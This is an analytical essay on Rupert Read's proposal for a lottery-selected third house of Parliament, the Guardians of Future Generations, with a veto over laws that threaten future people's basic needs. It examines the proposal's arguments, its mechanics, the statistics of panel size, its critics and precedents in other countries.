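# Rupert Read's Guardians of Future Generations: a citizens' veto on behalf of future people

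## Why does Read think future people need a veto?

Guardians of Future Generations is a proposal for a third house of the British Parliament, whose members, the Guardians, would be chosen by lottery from the general population, as juries are. They could block laws that threaten the basic needs of future people, meaning anyone who will be alive in the future, and above all those not yet born.

The idea comes from Rupert Read, a philosopher at the University of East Anglia who was also a Green Party councillor in Norwich from 2004 to 2011. Read (2012) developed it in *Guardians of the Future*, a report of about thirty pages for Green House, a green think tank that began in 2011 and that he chaired. He wrote it as a discussion paper for the Alliance for Future Generations, a coalition of British campaign groups and individuals who wanted politicians to think further ahead. He therefore presents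 much of the detail as options and invites disagreement, but he argues much more firmly for having Guardians at all.

### The democratic argument

Read starts from the definition of democracy as rule by the people, and he thinks "the people" is usually understood too narrowly. Even if Britain got proportional representation, a reformed upper house and a less powerful press, its rulers would still be only those adults who happen to be alive and on the electoral register. Read argues that a people is more than a momentary "time-slice", because it has a past and will go on. He borrows from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those still to be born.

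Burke's partnership joins the dead, the living and the unborn, and Read gives new power only to the unborn. He does so because the living can do little harm to the dead but a great deal to those who come later, and can even prevent them from existing. He thinks we owe the dead something too. The founders of Britain's building societies, which their own savers and borrowers owned, surely hoped these would outlast them, and he regrets that later generations turned many into ordinary companies. But such founders mostly wanted somebody to look after what came next, so our duty to the dead becomes a duty to future people. This partly answers Caroline Lucas, then leader of the Green Party, who was concerned about Burke trying to "govern beyond the grave", as Hanton (2012) reports from the launch. But Read's Guardians could also veto the repeal of an old law, and today's voters would then have to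 live with a decision of the dead.

If "the people" includes future people, present voters are ruling over others who have no say. Read calls this an "elective dictatorship of present people over future people". In *Parents for a Future* (2021), he quotes the Brundtland Commission, the UN body whose 1987 report popularised the term "sustainable development", which said that future generations "do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Read thinks having somebody speak up for them is not enough. The best precedent he could find, Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, could investigate and warn but had no formal power over new laws, and he judged it too weak. He thinks an excluded group needs the vote. Since people who do not exist yet cannot vote, he proposes the nearest equivalent, a proxy veto that would block laws on their behalf.

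Read argues for a veto rather than a few reserved seats in the Commons because future people will eventually far outnumber the living, provided we leave them a survivable world. They would outvote us every time if they could, so giving them a vote amounts to giving them a veto. Read makes the point about numbers only near the end of the 2012 report, but puts it at the centre of *A super-jury of guardians for future generations?*, a short version for the *Ecologist*.

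### Does outnumbering us justify a veto?

This last step is the weakest part of the case, because the headcount, if it worked, would justify far more than Read is asking for. If future people are the larger part of a single electorate, and numbers settle the matter, then they should set the taxes and choose the ministers, not just hold a veto. Read's Guardians may act only where basic needs and fundamental interests are at stake. In *Guardians for the future*, the abstract of a seminar at the University of Surrey, Read (2011) saw little case for replacing elected representatives on decisions that we can make about ourselves.

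It also has no natural stopping place. People born after 2100 will probably outnumber those alive in 2100, who would then have no better claim to the last word than we have, and the same is true of each later generation for as long as humanity lasts. There is also no reason to expect future people to vote as a bloc, since a law that helps the people of 2050 may hurt those of 2500. And if humanity does last, most of the votes belong to people in the very distant future. Yet Read sensibly departs from one person, one vote in an endnote, where he expects the Guardians' concern to peak with people near enough to imagine and to fade with distance, until those living two million years from now "will mostly have to look after themselves".

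Future people will outnumber us only if we let them, as Read admits wherever he uses the argument. Taken literally, this proviso has a perverse result. A law so harmful that hardly anyone came after it would face hardly any future voters, and a law that ended humanity would face none, so the argument would justify the veto best against moderate harms and not at all against extinction. The obvious repair is to count the people who would exist if we behaved well, but then the electorate consists of possible people, and which of them count depends on the law under vote. Read's draft oath for the Guardians leans toward this approach, since they would promise to work so that nothing Britain does "prevents them from being". A duty to bring people into existence is much more contentious than a duty not to harm those who will exist anyway, and Read does not argue for it separately.

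By 2021 Read had seen part of the difficulty. Right after writing that future people would outvote us, he added that true democracy "is not simply about majorities" and that people should seek decisions that are best for everyone. This concession does little to weaken his case, because the veto doesn't depend on future people outnumbering us. Constitutions often bar ordinary majorities from doing certain harms to small groups, and that protection doesn't depend on the group's size. Future people have a similar claim however few they turn out to be, because our decisions can wreck their lives and they can't vote, bargain or retaliate. This supports a veto over grave harm, which is roughly what Read proposes, but leaves open whether the veto should belong to a new house or to a court enforcing rights.

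*Establishing a body of 'Guardians for future generations'*, a University of East Anglia case study of the effects of Read's research, describes another version of his argument. It starts from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who tied legitimacy to free discussion among everyone a decision affects. Read suggests that future people belong in that discussion and that the community cannot legitimately decide without their consent. This avoids the counting problem but seems to ask too much, since hardly any law could win the consent of everyone who will ever live.

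### Care, and three conditions

Read offers a separate argument for readers who will never accept unborn people as members of the electorate. Since future people clearly need protection and politics is short-sighted, he says, anyone who doubts the democratic case may "substitute a 'care-based' case". According to the University of East Anglia, he chose the word "guardian" to evoke the care of children, and he thinks attitudes based on justice alone are insufficient. In the 2021 book, he relies much more on care. He argues that caring for your children means caring about what they will most value, including their own children, and so on through every later generation.

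The argument from care has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how many people there will be. But while a parent's love is a reason to protect someone, it doesn't settle who should hold which power, and an ombudsman or a strict climate law could express it as well as a veto could. Read also needs to show that weaker institutions fail, which depends on the record of bodies like Hungary's ombudsman for future generations. The democratic argument has faults, but it is at least an attempt to explain why we would owe future people power as well as kindness.

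Whichever route the reader takes, Read sets three conditions for a remedy. It must have stronger powers than any institution yet enacted. It must not assume in advance what care for the future would involve. He writes that a scheme is useless if it even looks like a way of bypassing democracy to impose a "green" solution. Finally, the remedy must enhance democracy and give citizens more power, because "technocratic tinkering" would waste the little time and money that campaigners have.

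The first two conditions are in tension, since the stronger the body, the more its politics matter. They also explain why Read rejected extra votes as a way to give the future some weight. The political theorist Andrew Dobson had proposed them for sustainability-minded citizens, and Hungary was then discussing an extra vote for mothers of young children. Read objects that Dobson's plan looks like an attempt to "corrupt" the electoral system in favour of one agenda, whereas the Guardians would leave everyone's vote unchanged and add a procedure whose results nobody can know beforehand. This objection seems right against Dobson but is weaker against the Hungarian idea, because mothers of young children vote for all sorts of parties. The problem with the Hungarian idea is that it would give some citizens more say over everything, including matters with no bearing on the future.

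### From a blog post to a third house

Read had run into the suspicion behind his second condition early on. In *All Government decisions should be subject to veto*, a short post on the political blog Left Foot Forward, Read (2009) proposed giving an individual or small group a potential veto over every major decision at any level of government. He already called them guardians and pointed to Hungary, but he didn't say how to choose them. The first commenter, Tim Worstall, took the plan as a request to give the Green Party a veto over everything. Read replied, with a winking face, that future people would surely be more likely to vote for the precautionary principle (the rule that whoever proposes an action with potentially grave, irreversible harm must show it is safe) than for the Conservatives. Another reader objected that future people might not vote for precaution if practising it today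 made them poorer.

A year later, in written evidence to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee in 2010, he proposed a method. The Guardians would be chosen by lot and sit in a reformed upper house, which could pass a bill only if both the Guardians and the remaining members voted for it. Peter Roderick, an environmental lawyer, cites that evidence in *Taking the longer view* (2010), a survey of ten ways to build the long term into British government. He lists a separate new chamber as his first option and a committee or panel within an existing house as his second, without recommending either. The difficulty he sees with a panel is that it would be under the authority of the whole house and would have to fit its powers around that. He also notes that a small group in Switzerland proposed a third chamber for the future when the country was rewriting its constitution in the 1990s,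 but did not succeed.

By 2012 Read had moved the Guardians to a third house in his proposal. He presents this as a matter of clarity and elegance, and a detail open to debate. But he also insists that the Guardians need not wait for House of Lords reform and would matter even more if that reform failed.

In the 2021 book, citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly selected people who hear evidence and deliberate, would first plan an emergency response to the climate crisis. Green House's *Parents For A Future*, a review of the book, points out that such assemblies were a demand of Extinction Rebellion, the protest movement for which Read had been a national spokesperson. Once the assemblies were well under way, the Guardians would take responsibility for the long term, as a special citizens' assembly at each level from the local to the global. Their powers are much the same as in 2012, but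 Read's opinion of the institutions around them had fallen. He now wrote that representative democracy had patently failed to head off the ecological crisis.

### The launch and the claim about the United Nations

Green House launched the report at the House of Commons on 10 January 2012. Lucas spoke, along with Labour's Jon Cruddas and Norman Baker, a Liberal Democrat junior minister. Hanton found the MPs enthusiastic about constitutional change against short-termism, though Baker was only "guardedly supportive" of the Guardians themselves. Sándor Fülöp, the Hungarian ombudsman, sent a message of support. Press coverage was mixed. In openDemocracy's *Guardians of Britain's future generations?*, Read mentions that the *Telegraph* called the idea of looking after the unborn "megalomaniac".

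The proposal had some influence on the British debate. Roderick testified for the university that giving guardians law-making powers had not been part of the discussion before Read. He was not a detached witness, since Read's report thanks him for substantive suggestions, but Roderick's 2010 survey, which refers to Read's evidence, supports his account.

The University of East Anglia made a larger claim, that the idea had partly influenced the United Nations. According to the university, drafts of Read's report circulated in the Alliance for Future Generations during 2011. On 28 October the Alliance produced a paper asking for High Commissioners for Future Generations, written for Rio+20, the UN conference on sustainable development due the following June. In January 2012 the first draft of the conference's outcome document mentioned such a post. On 22 June, as the conference closed, Secretary-General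 Ban Ki-moon announced that he would appoint a Special Representative for Future Generations. The university argued that because the UN's drafters had access to the Alliance's paper and wrote something similar, it was "reasonable to assume some causation".

Access and similarity are weak evidence. The Alliance for Future Generations presented its paper as a working group's text for further discussion, not as a settled position. The United Nations had invited ideas from nine "major groups", including farmers and trade unions, so the drafters also had access to many other submissions. Global Issues' *Activists Call for Creation of High Commissioner for Future Generations at Rio+20* (2012) instead credits the World Future Council, a foundation based in Hamburg and London, with getting the proposal into the draft together with partner organisations. Both accounts could be partly true, but the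 university doesn't mention the second.

The Rio proposal was also weaker than Read's. Down To Earth's *Guardians for the future* quotes the draft as referring to "an ombudsperson or high commissioner", and the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012) complained that states would promise only "to further consider" creating one. A single official without a veto is close to the Hungarian model, which Read had written his report to go beyond. He called the Rio proposal a "modest version" of his own. If his campaigning did influence it, he helped advance a design he thought inadequate.

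The modest version was also dropped during the negotiations. Down To Earth reported that several countries were trying to remove it, and in June Vincent (2012), a British youth activist at the conference, protested that the high-level representative for future generations had been deleted from the text. Only Ban's announcement remained. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, welcomed it and expected the holder of the post to be "a kind of travelling advert for sustainability". The university wrote of the "creation of this new UN magistracy in 2012", but in the same account it said the details of the post were still under discussion, and it named no appointee.

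## How would the Guardians be chosen, and how would their veto work?

Read's Guardians for Britain would be far more powerful than the UN post that governments refused to create at Rio. They would form a third house above the House of Commons and the House of Lords, or above any elected senate that might replace the Lords. Read considered giving the upper house the duty to protect future people, but he predicted that the duty would get lost among its other work and become a "tick-box exercise". He thought Guardians sworn to that duty alone would take it more seriously.

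When the government abandoned Lords reform later in 2012, Read was briefly willing to accept a weaker body. In *What next after Clegg's Lords-reform?*, an open letter to the deputy prime minister, he suggested an upper-house committee that could only send provisions back for reconsideration. By the following year, in *An immodest proposal to revolutionise an ailing institution*, he was asking for the third house again.

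Roderick found no constitutional or legal reason Parliament could not create such a house, though it would have to amend the Parliament Act 1911. Under that Act the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, so Guardians with a real veto would have a power the Lords lost a century ago. Read wrote in his 2011 seminar abstract that he wanted the veto to formally replace the royal assent, the monarch's approval of each bill, which has been a formality for three hundred years.

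### The powers

Accounts of the Guardians' powers differ, partly because Read's report is inconsistent. Its opening summary lists a veto, a right to review major administrative decisions and a power to initiate legislation. The body of the report makes the last two optional and adds a second core power, to force a review of existing law. The Green Party's press release for the launch, *Radical thinktank report calls for institution of ‘guardians' for future generations*, describes the core powers correctly. The voting rules below are Read's tentative suggestions.

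| Power | Status | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Veto a new bill, or part of one | Core | Majority |
| Force a review of an existing law, after a petition | Core | Majority |
| Strike down an existing law, or part of one | Optional | Unanimity, or close to it |
| Review major administrative decisions | Optional | Not specified |
| Initiate legislation | Optional | Not specified; perhaps open to sub-groups |

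The veto also covers repeals, so the Guardians could stop a government from repealing a climate law, for example. They might also be able to block their own abolition. Abolishing them would take a bill, and unless the founding law made an exception, they could argue that the bill threatened future people and veto it. Read doesn't discuss this case.

The power to force a review is much vaguer. Read compares it to the assessments that public bodies make of how their policies affect equality. He thinks these have achieved little because nobody enforced them. The Guardians might enforce similar "Future Generations Impact Assessments". But he doesn't say who would carry out a review, or what would happen if the reviewers decided the law was fine. Unless somebody fills these gaps, most of the Guardians' power would come from the veto.

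Read wants the Guardians to strike down existing laws only when they are nearly unanimous, because he fears "a chaos of sudden collapsing law-books". He would also accept an overwhelming majority, or the Quaker practice in which a dissenting minority chooses not to block a clear majority. He thinks this power could fit within the present constitution and that only the review of administrative decisions would need a new settlement. Roderick thinks both powers would need one, and he seems to be right. A veto adds a step to making a law, whereas striking down would let one house undo a law that the other two had passed and still wanted.

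The Guardians would have a limited power to initiate legislation. They would write a green paper (a discussion document), and the government would have to try to turn it into a white paper, which sets out firmer plans, but nobody would have to pass a bill. Read includes this power mainly because without it the Guardians might get a reputation as "nay-sayers".

### Who could stop the Guardians?

Read suggests that a bill would go to the Guardians only if a small percentage of the upper house's members flagged it as important for future people, after the house had scrutinised it. The Guardians might have a light procedure for some of these bills and a full one for others, and he expects them to approve many without much discussion. He leaves the percentage open. If it were high, a government with enough loyal members could keep a bill away from the Guardians, but if it were low, any opposition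 party could reach it and would be tempted to flag every bill it disliked.

A government that lost could appeal to the Supreme Court only on the grounds that the Guardians had broken their procedures, for instance by failing to deliberate adequately, or had exceeded their remit. It could not argue that they had reached the wrong decision. Read defends this limit by pointing out that future people have no appeal against our decisions either.

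In practice, judges would find it hard to decide whether a veto fell within the Guardians' remit without also judging its merits. The remit is the basic needs of future people, so the judges would have to say what a basic need is. Read's wording, that a matter must be "reasonably judged" to affect those needs, suggests that they should be fairly lenient. He has no firm view on whether the Guardians could tackle inequality today because of its long-run effects. If they could, most budgets would fall within their remit.

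Read would also allow appeals to the European Court of Human Rights. That court hears complaints against states from individuals and private organisations, so it could help someone whose rights a veto had damaged, but not a government whose bill had been vetoed. Read also wants states to amend the European Convention on Human Rights to protect future people, and hopes they will have done so before any Guardians take office. He cites a 2009 recommendation by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly as evidence of movement in this direction. Roderick records that the Council's Committee of Ministers rejected the recommendation in June 2010, which Read doesn't mention.

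### An invented bill

Suppose a government introduces a bill to build nuclear power stations that lets the operators put off planning for the waste until the stations close. Read guesses that the Guardians would have graver doubts about nuclear power than today's politicians do, because the waste stays toxic for so long. Gaian Economics' *Who Will Guard Future Generations?* (2012), a blog post welcoming his report, makes the stronger claim that they would hardly support new stations if nobody knew how to dispose of the waste.

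Both the Commons and the upper house pass the bill, but 25 of the upper house's 400 members flag it, which is enough if the threshold is five per cent. The Guardians then hold public hearings. Geologists warn of leaks thousands of years from now, while climate scientists say that without the stations Britain will burn more gas, which would also hurt future people. The Guardians could reasonably let the bill through, but suppose they vote eight to four to veto only clause 9, and publish their reasons.

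Read doesn't settle what a partial veto does to the rest of a bill. If the rest became law, Britain might get ten stations and no rule about their waste, which could be worse than what the Guardians had objected to. Sending the whole bill back would be safer. The government might first ask the Supreme Court to overturn the veto, but it could not win by showing that the waste was harmless. So it rewrites clause 9 to require a funded disposal site before any station opens. Both houses pass the new version, some members flag it again, and the Guardians approve it. If a later government tried to repeal the new clause, the Guardians of the day could veto the repeal.

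Read expects some back-and-forth of this kind and suggests borrowing rules from the United States, where the House and the Senate have to agree on a text. He also expects ministers to start consulting the Guardians early, at the green-paper stage, to avoid wasting time on bills that would fail. He hopes everyone in politics would eventually absorb the Guardians' values. The early consultation seems likely, since ministers want their bills to pass. The change of values seems less likely, because ministers could learn what a particular group of Guardians will accept without coming to care more about the people of 2100.

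The example makes the veto look broader than it would be. British ministers normally approve power stations one at a time under existing planning laws, and the veto would not cover those approvals. Roderick lists this among the disadvantages of a third house. The Guardians could force a review of the planning law, but to challenge the approval of a particular station they would need the optional power over administrative decisions. That option looks close to essential, at least for nuclear power.

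### Why a lottery?

In the *Ecologist*, Read argued that electing the Guardians makes little sense because future people should be the ones to elect them, and they can't. In his report, he adds that elected Guardians might not focus enough on the future. Voters might also see them as illegitimate, or as so legitimate that they undermined the Commons. Members chosen by lot would owe nothing to a party and would not have to think about the next election, and nobody could dismiss them as "those experts" or "those politicians". Read also thinks that none of us is especially well placed to speak for people who don't exist yet, so everyone should have an equal chance of being called on to do it.

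The fact that future people can't vote is a weaker reason for choosing Guardians by lottery than Read thinks, since future people haven't chosen a lottery either. Freedom from party and electoral pressure is a better reason, though it doesn't show whether people chosen at random would do the job well.

Everyone on the electoral register would be in the draw unless they opted out on the registration form. Read rejects a pool of volunteers because it would be too small and would include some of the people least suited to the role. He also rejects quotas for class, gender or age, which other advocates of sortition had recommended for the Commons or the Lords. He argues that people would disagree endlessly about which groups to count, and that a woman who filled a women's quota might seem to be there to speak for women, when the Guardians' whole job is to represent future people, a group none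 of them belongs to. He also cites the statistical worry that balancing a group on some characteristics can make it less representative on others.

### Life as a Guardian

Read proposes a single term of about five to eight years. The draw would take place about a year before the term began, so that people had time to decide whether to accept and then to train. They would study basic law and consensus decision-making, work on their emotional intelligence and go out to see the "ecosystem services" that human well-being depends on. The last part of this training is hard to reconcile with his insistence that the scheme should not favour a green agenda. They would then swear at a public ceremony to "represent and uphold the basic needs of future people". The draft oath mentions only the future people of the United Kingdom, but Read expects the Guardians to think about other countries too, because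 climate change is global and families migrate.

Read suggests that Guardians keep their old pay and receive generous expenses "(but not corruptly so!)", or alternatively that they all earn the average national wage. Keeping their old pay would mean paying a surgeon several times as much as a cleaner for the same work, but the average wage would give the surgeon a strong reason to refuse. Read would also offer help with childcare and the care of elderly relatives, since many people could not otherwise accept.

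Lawyers, facilitators and academic advisers would support the Guardians, who could also summon witnesses. Read warns against letting the staff gain too much power over the Guardians, as he thinks civil servants may have over ministers. The Guardians would normally deliberate in public and would not meet businesspeople privately. A Guardian could be removed for incapacity or neglect of duty, but not for an unpopular decision. The Guardians would account for their decisions mainly by giving reasons, as Supreme Court judges do, though Read says their ultimate accountability would be to posterity.

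### Starting with councils

To make the plan less alarming, Read suggests starting with local Guardians, who would oversee councils. They might only advise, but he would prefer them to have roughly the same powers over a council as the national Guardians would have over Parliament. They would serve for about 24 days spread over six years. For the first seven years or so there would be no national Guardians, except perhaps a "shadow" group for practice. After that, people might have to serve a term as a local Guardian before becoming a national one.

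Read thinks land-use planning is the natural place to begin, because the same decision involves old buildings, present demands and worries about the future. But he imagines local Guardians meeting quarterly or at most monthly, or when the need arose. Councils decide many planning applications within weeks, so to keep up, the Guardians would need their own way to filter applications or many more meetings.

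Local service would also make the national lottery less equal. Rutland has about 40,000 people and Birmingham has more than a million, so if every council had twelve Guardians, a Rutland resident would be over twenty times as likely to serve as a Birmingham resident. Rutland would be heavily over-represented in the national pool unless the organisers weighted the second draw to correct for this.

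Read and other members of the Alliance for Future Generations hoped to run a pilot of local Guardians. The University of East Anglia also mentions an experiment with a mock "super-jury" at a London event in April 2012, but doesn't say what happened.

### Twelve or 144?

Read suggests twelve Guardians, mainly to borrow the legitimacy of the jury, but could see a case for any number from about 7 to 144. The jury is a poor guide to size because its number seems to have been chosen for religious reasons. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a Welsh king who is said to have picked twelve in 725 to match the apostles.

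A larger body of Guardians would be more likely to vote as the majority of citizens would. Suppose that 40% of citizens want to block a bill, and that each Guardian votes independently, as a randomly chosen citizen would. The chance that exactly *j* out of *n* Guardians want to block it is C(*n*, *j*) × 0.4^*j* × 0.6^(*n*−*j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Adding up the cases from 7 to 12 gives a 15.8% chance that a majority of twelve Guardians would want to block the bill. With 144 Guardians, adding up the cases from 73 to 144 gives a 0.6% chance. If 60% of citizens wanted a veto, the chance that a majority of Guardians would too is about 67% with twelve members and 99% with 144.

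These figures are only illustrative, since real Guardians would hear evidence, influence one another and perhaps change their minds. Brustle and colleagues use political scientist James Fishkin's standard that a panel should decide roughly what the whole population would decide if it deliberated. By that standard, the 40% should be the share of citizens who would still want to block the bill after hearing the evidence. Read might reply that the Guardians are meant to represent future people, not the public's present views. But he also wants the public to accept them because they are "roughly representative" of everyone alive today, and a group of twelve often would not be.

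Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, studied a randomly chosen committee that decides a series of yes-or-no issues by majority vote. They compared how often citizens would disagree with its decisions and with the results of a referendum on every issue. In the worst case, a committee of three produces about 32% more disagreement than referendums. This excess shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the committee's size, so going from 12 members to 144 would cut it by a factor of about three and a half. Population size makes little difference. Brustle and colleagues likewise found that the panel size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on how many people it represents, so local Guardians in Norwich would need about as many members as the national body.

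Read's Guardians would serve for years, and they would presumably all start at once, since he has them train together. An unrepresentative draw could therefore affect every major bill for most of a decade, whereas an unrepresentative jury affects only one trial. Replacing a few members each year would limit the effect of any one draw.

Another remedy would be a stricter voting rule. A jury in England needs at least ten of its twelve members to agree on a verdict, whereas Read would let seven Guardians block a bill that both other houses had passed. If a veto took ten votes, a view with 40% support would succeed only about 0.3% of the time. But a view with 60% support would succeed only about 8% of the time, so the stricter rule would prevent bad vetoes mostly by making all vetoes rare.

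That is a poor trade for somebody who fears irreversible harm, since a government can amend and reintroduce a bill that the Guardians wrongly blocked. A body of nearer to 144 members, voting by simple majority, would suit Read's purposes better than one of twelve. But it would cost more, and its members would find it harder to know and trust one another and to reach decisions much as Quakers do, as Read hopes they will.

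## What are the strongest objections, and does Read answer them?

### Should twelve unelected people be able to overrule Parliament?

Michael Bartlet, a mediator who teaches law at SOAS in London, replied to Read on the day of the launch. In openDemocracy's *How can Britain protect the interests of future generations?*, he agreed that Britain needed some constitutional device to protect long-term interests. But he argued that a lottery no more guarantees wisdom than aristocratic birth does, since some of the people it picks may be "feckless". He preferred a parliamentary committee that could question ministers and examine every bill for its effect on the future. The Commons could ignore the committee, but would first have to explain why.

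Read claims that juries behave well on average, though he doesn't claim that a lottery picks wise people. He adds that anyone who rejects juries on principle is rejecting democracy too. That is a fair answer to the comparison with aristocrats. But a jury decides what happened, under a law that politicians wrote and a judge explains, and its verdict binds one defendant. The Guardians would decide whether the law itself should exist. The record of juries is a reason to trust random citizens to listen to evidence, but a weak reason to give them the final say on policy.

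Other critics saw a danger of unaccountable power. Brendan O'Neill attacked the plan in the *Telegraph* five days before the launch. Read remembered the article for the word "megalomaniac". In a House of Lords debate about a proposed commission for future generations, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Policy-making* (2019), a peer feared autocrats "divorced from the disciplines of the ballot box". The Guardians would be unlikely autocrats, because their core powers would let them stop a government from acting but not order it to do anything. The exception is their veto on repeals, which could prolong a sacrifice that an earlier parliament had chosen.

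Alex Stevenson, a political journalist, argued in *Giving the unborn their say* that the Guardians were pointless as well as "utterly undemocratic". If Britons can't put their descendants' interests first, he reasoned, neither can a super-jury drawn from among them, and if they can, the super-jury is unnecessary. This assumes that people behave the same way in every role. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme (2021), in *The Green Case for a Randomly Selected Chamber*, describe experiments that suggest otherwise. A citizens' jury in Hertfordshire in 1996 became much more worried about waste after studying it. Ten members came to think less of incineration, and three came to think more of it. In Vermont, people who deliberated about the state's energy supply raised their average score on factual questions by 39.5%. Neither group had power over legislation, though, so nobody knows whether a veto would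 have made them more careful or more partisan.

Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme are Read's nearest academic allies, since they want a permanent chamber chosen by lot, partly for the sake of the environment. But they wouldn't give it a veto, because voters can't remove people they never elected. Their chamber could send bills back for a second reading, propose amendments and initiate laws, but the elected chamber would have the last word if the two still disagreed. They also cite a French survey about the 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate, which could only make recommendations. About 60% of respondents thought the convention legitimate, but only 16% thought it entirely so. The public would presumably be less willing to accept a body that could block laws.

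The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, campaigns for a House of Citizens to replace the Lords. If that house inherited the Lords' powers, it could delay most bills but not stop them, so it too would be closer to Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme's chamber than to Read's.

Sutherland, in *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do*, makes a more theoretical objection. A random sample resembles the public only as a whole, as an opinion poll does. If it hears advocates on both sides and votes in secret, the result is a reasonable guide to what an informed public would want. But a single member who proposes a law or persuades the others doesn't represent anybody, because one person isn't a sample and nobody elected them. The veto survives this objection better than the rest of Read's plan. A veto is a yes-or-no judgement on a text that other people wrote, and Sutherland thinks a random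 sample can make such judgements, provided it is large enough. The parts of the plan that involve initiating laws and reaching consensus by discussion fail his test.

### Who would turn the job down?

All of this assumes that the Guardians would be a random sample. Read lets people opt out when they register to vote and again when the lottery picks them, and he expects many to do so. Refusing the Default's *Oh. The Greens have got a think tank* (2012), a blog post from the day after the launch, lists the likely refusers, including people who are in poor health, care for relatives, would hate the publicity, or lack confidence or interest in politics. Most of these groups already have little political influence. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme expect the same problem in their own chamber, with a strong bias towards richer and higher-status members.

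The bias could be large. Suppose a third of citizens follow politics closely and 30% of them would accept a seat, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the organisers drew 300 names, they would get 30 acceptances from the 100 keen followers and 10 from the other 200. A third of the public would then fill three-quarters of the seats. Appointing 144 Guardians instead of twelve wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not this kind of bias.

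Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme would use quotas to correct part of it, but Read rejects quotas. Equality by Lot's *The representativity of a random sample* (2016) argues that the only real cure is compulsory service, as for court juries. Few people would accept a law that forced them into a new career for seven years. But a government could reasonably compel them to serve for a few weeks, so a new and much larger jury could hear each bill that the upper house flagged. These juries would lack the year of training Read wants, but they would be far more like the court juries whose legitimacy he hopes to borrow.

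Short service would also make bribery and lobbying harder. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme point out that people chosen by lot have made no promises and answer to no party, which makes them good listeners but also good targets for lobbyists. They think a chamber without the final say would attract less of this pressure. Read replies that the public would watch the Guardians too closely for corruption to succeed. But with twelve Guardians and majority voting, a company would need to win over only six of them to save a bill from the veto, and it would have years to do so.

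### Would the Guardians know any better than MPs?

Refusing the Default objects that all laws are meant to affect the future, so somebody has to explain why twelve random people would predict those effects better than Parliament does. The blogger adds that the Guardians would have to be significantly better at this than MPs to justify their existence, and jokes that they might cut the road maintenance budget because everyone in the future will have a flying car. If two experts disagree about whether something will be dangerous in 200 years, a year of training won't tell the Guardians which one is right, and they will probably believe the more persuasive one.

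Read relies on the Guardians' training and expert advisers, and he doubts that MPs can understand many subjects that well-advised citizens can't. Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme support him, citing studies in which lay panels coped with biotechnology, human genetics and electoral reform. But understanding a subject doesn't mean being able to predict its effects a century ahead, and no panel has a record of doing that.

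Read's restriction of the Guardians to basic needs helps his case more than the experts do. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues blame political short-termism partly on the difficulty of working out exactly what future generations' interests are. Their basic needs are much easier to identify. Nobody knows how the people of 2150 will travel, but they will need clean water and enough food. The Guardians would still have to guess how a law would affect the water supply.

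He could also have said that MPs' main problem is often motivation. A minister may know that a flood defence is worth building and still delay it, because the money must be spent this year and the flood may not come until after the minister has retired. Guardians with no election to fight would have less reason to delay, so they could improve on Parliament without being any better at forecasting. This answers the blogger, at least where the experts broadly agree.

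In his 2021 book, Read adds an exercise in which people speak as one of their own descendants. It might well make the Guardians care more, but it can't give them new information. Two Guardians who disagreed about nuclear power would probably imagine descendants who disagreed about it too. In the caption to his *Ecologist* article, Read calls us all "equally qualified to connect with what people of the future need", but this claim has the same weakness, because equally qualified people can all be wrong.

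### Do future people's needs ever conflict with ours?

Refusing the Default points out that campaigners against abortion could quote the oath, which promises that nothing Britain does will prevent future people "from being". Read argues in an endnote that the Guardians needn't get into arguments about abortion, because it concerns one particular potential life, whereas they would protect future people in general. He says future people's needs "will never need to be weighed directly in the balance against ours", because future people don't threaten us. Read's distinction is reasonable, but the oath doesn't contain it, and it would be simpler to delete the phrase.

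The wider claim is wrong, because people's needs can conflict without either side threatening the other. For example, using antibiotics more freely can save patients today but also breeds resistant bacteria that may kill patients in fifty years. If a bill made a last-resort antibiotic easier to get, the Guardians would have to weigh the lives of present patients against those of future ones. Elsewhere in the report, Read calls for a rebalancing "away from individual rights for present people", which would hardly be necessary if present and future people's needs never conflicted.

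The claim that needs never conflict is wrong, and if it were true, it would also weaken Read's case for Guardians. Refusing the Default argues that anything harmful to future people already harms somebody alive, so a parliament that listened properly to everyone alive would protect the future as well. This argument fails because some harms fall mostly on later people. For example, seas will go on rising for centuries because of gases we emit now.

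Read could reply that the Commons and the upper house already represent the living, so the Guardians don't need to. But the Guardians would have the final say, and their oath mentions only future people. They should at least have a duty to consider the basic needs of people alive today.

### Would the Guardians last?

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan reject the Guardians in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024, first appeared in 2018), mainly because they think politicians would soon abolish them. They also share Bartlet's doubts about the lottery. They compared bodies in six countries and discussed a British one that the government had scrapped. The five most relevant bodies are below.

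| Body | Founded | Power over new laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | None beyond research and advice | Became permanent |
| UK Sustainable Development Commission | 2000 | Advice | Government scrapped it in 2010 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 | Opinions, its own bills, and an informal power to hold bills up | Nobody replaced the first commissioner |
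| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008 | Comment | Lost its independence in January 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner | 2016 | None | Outlasted the Hungarian and Israeli originals |

The Hungarian ombudsman was strong in other ways. He could enter property, demand information, call for an end to activities that damaged the environment and ask the Constitutional Court to intervene. His office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year. Then the Fidesz party wrote a new constitution that merged Hungary's four ombudsmen into one office. From the month Read launched his report, the ombudsman for future generations was a deputy who could speak only through his superior.

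The Knesset let the Israeli commission's five-year mandate lapse. Some Knesset members felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Jones and colleagues credit the commission with "an effective veto power", but János Zlinszky, who worked for the Hungarian ombudsman, told Read that this power was only implicit and procedural.

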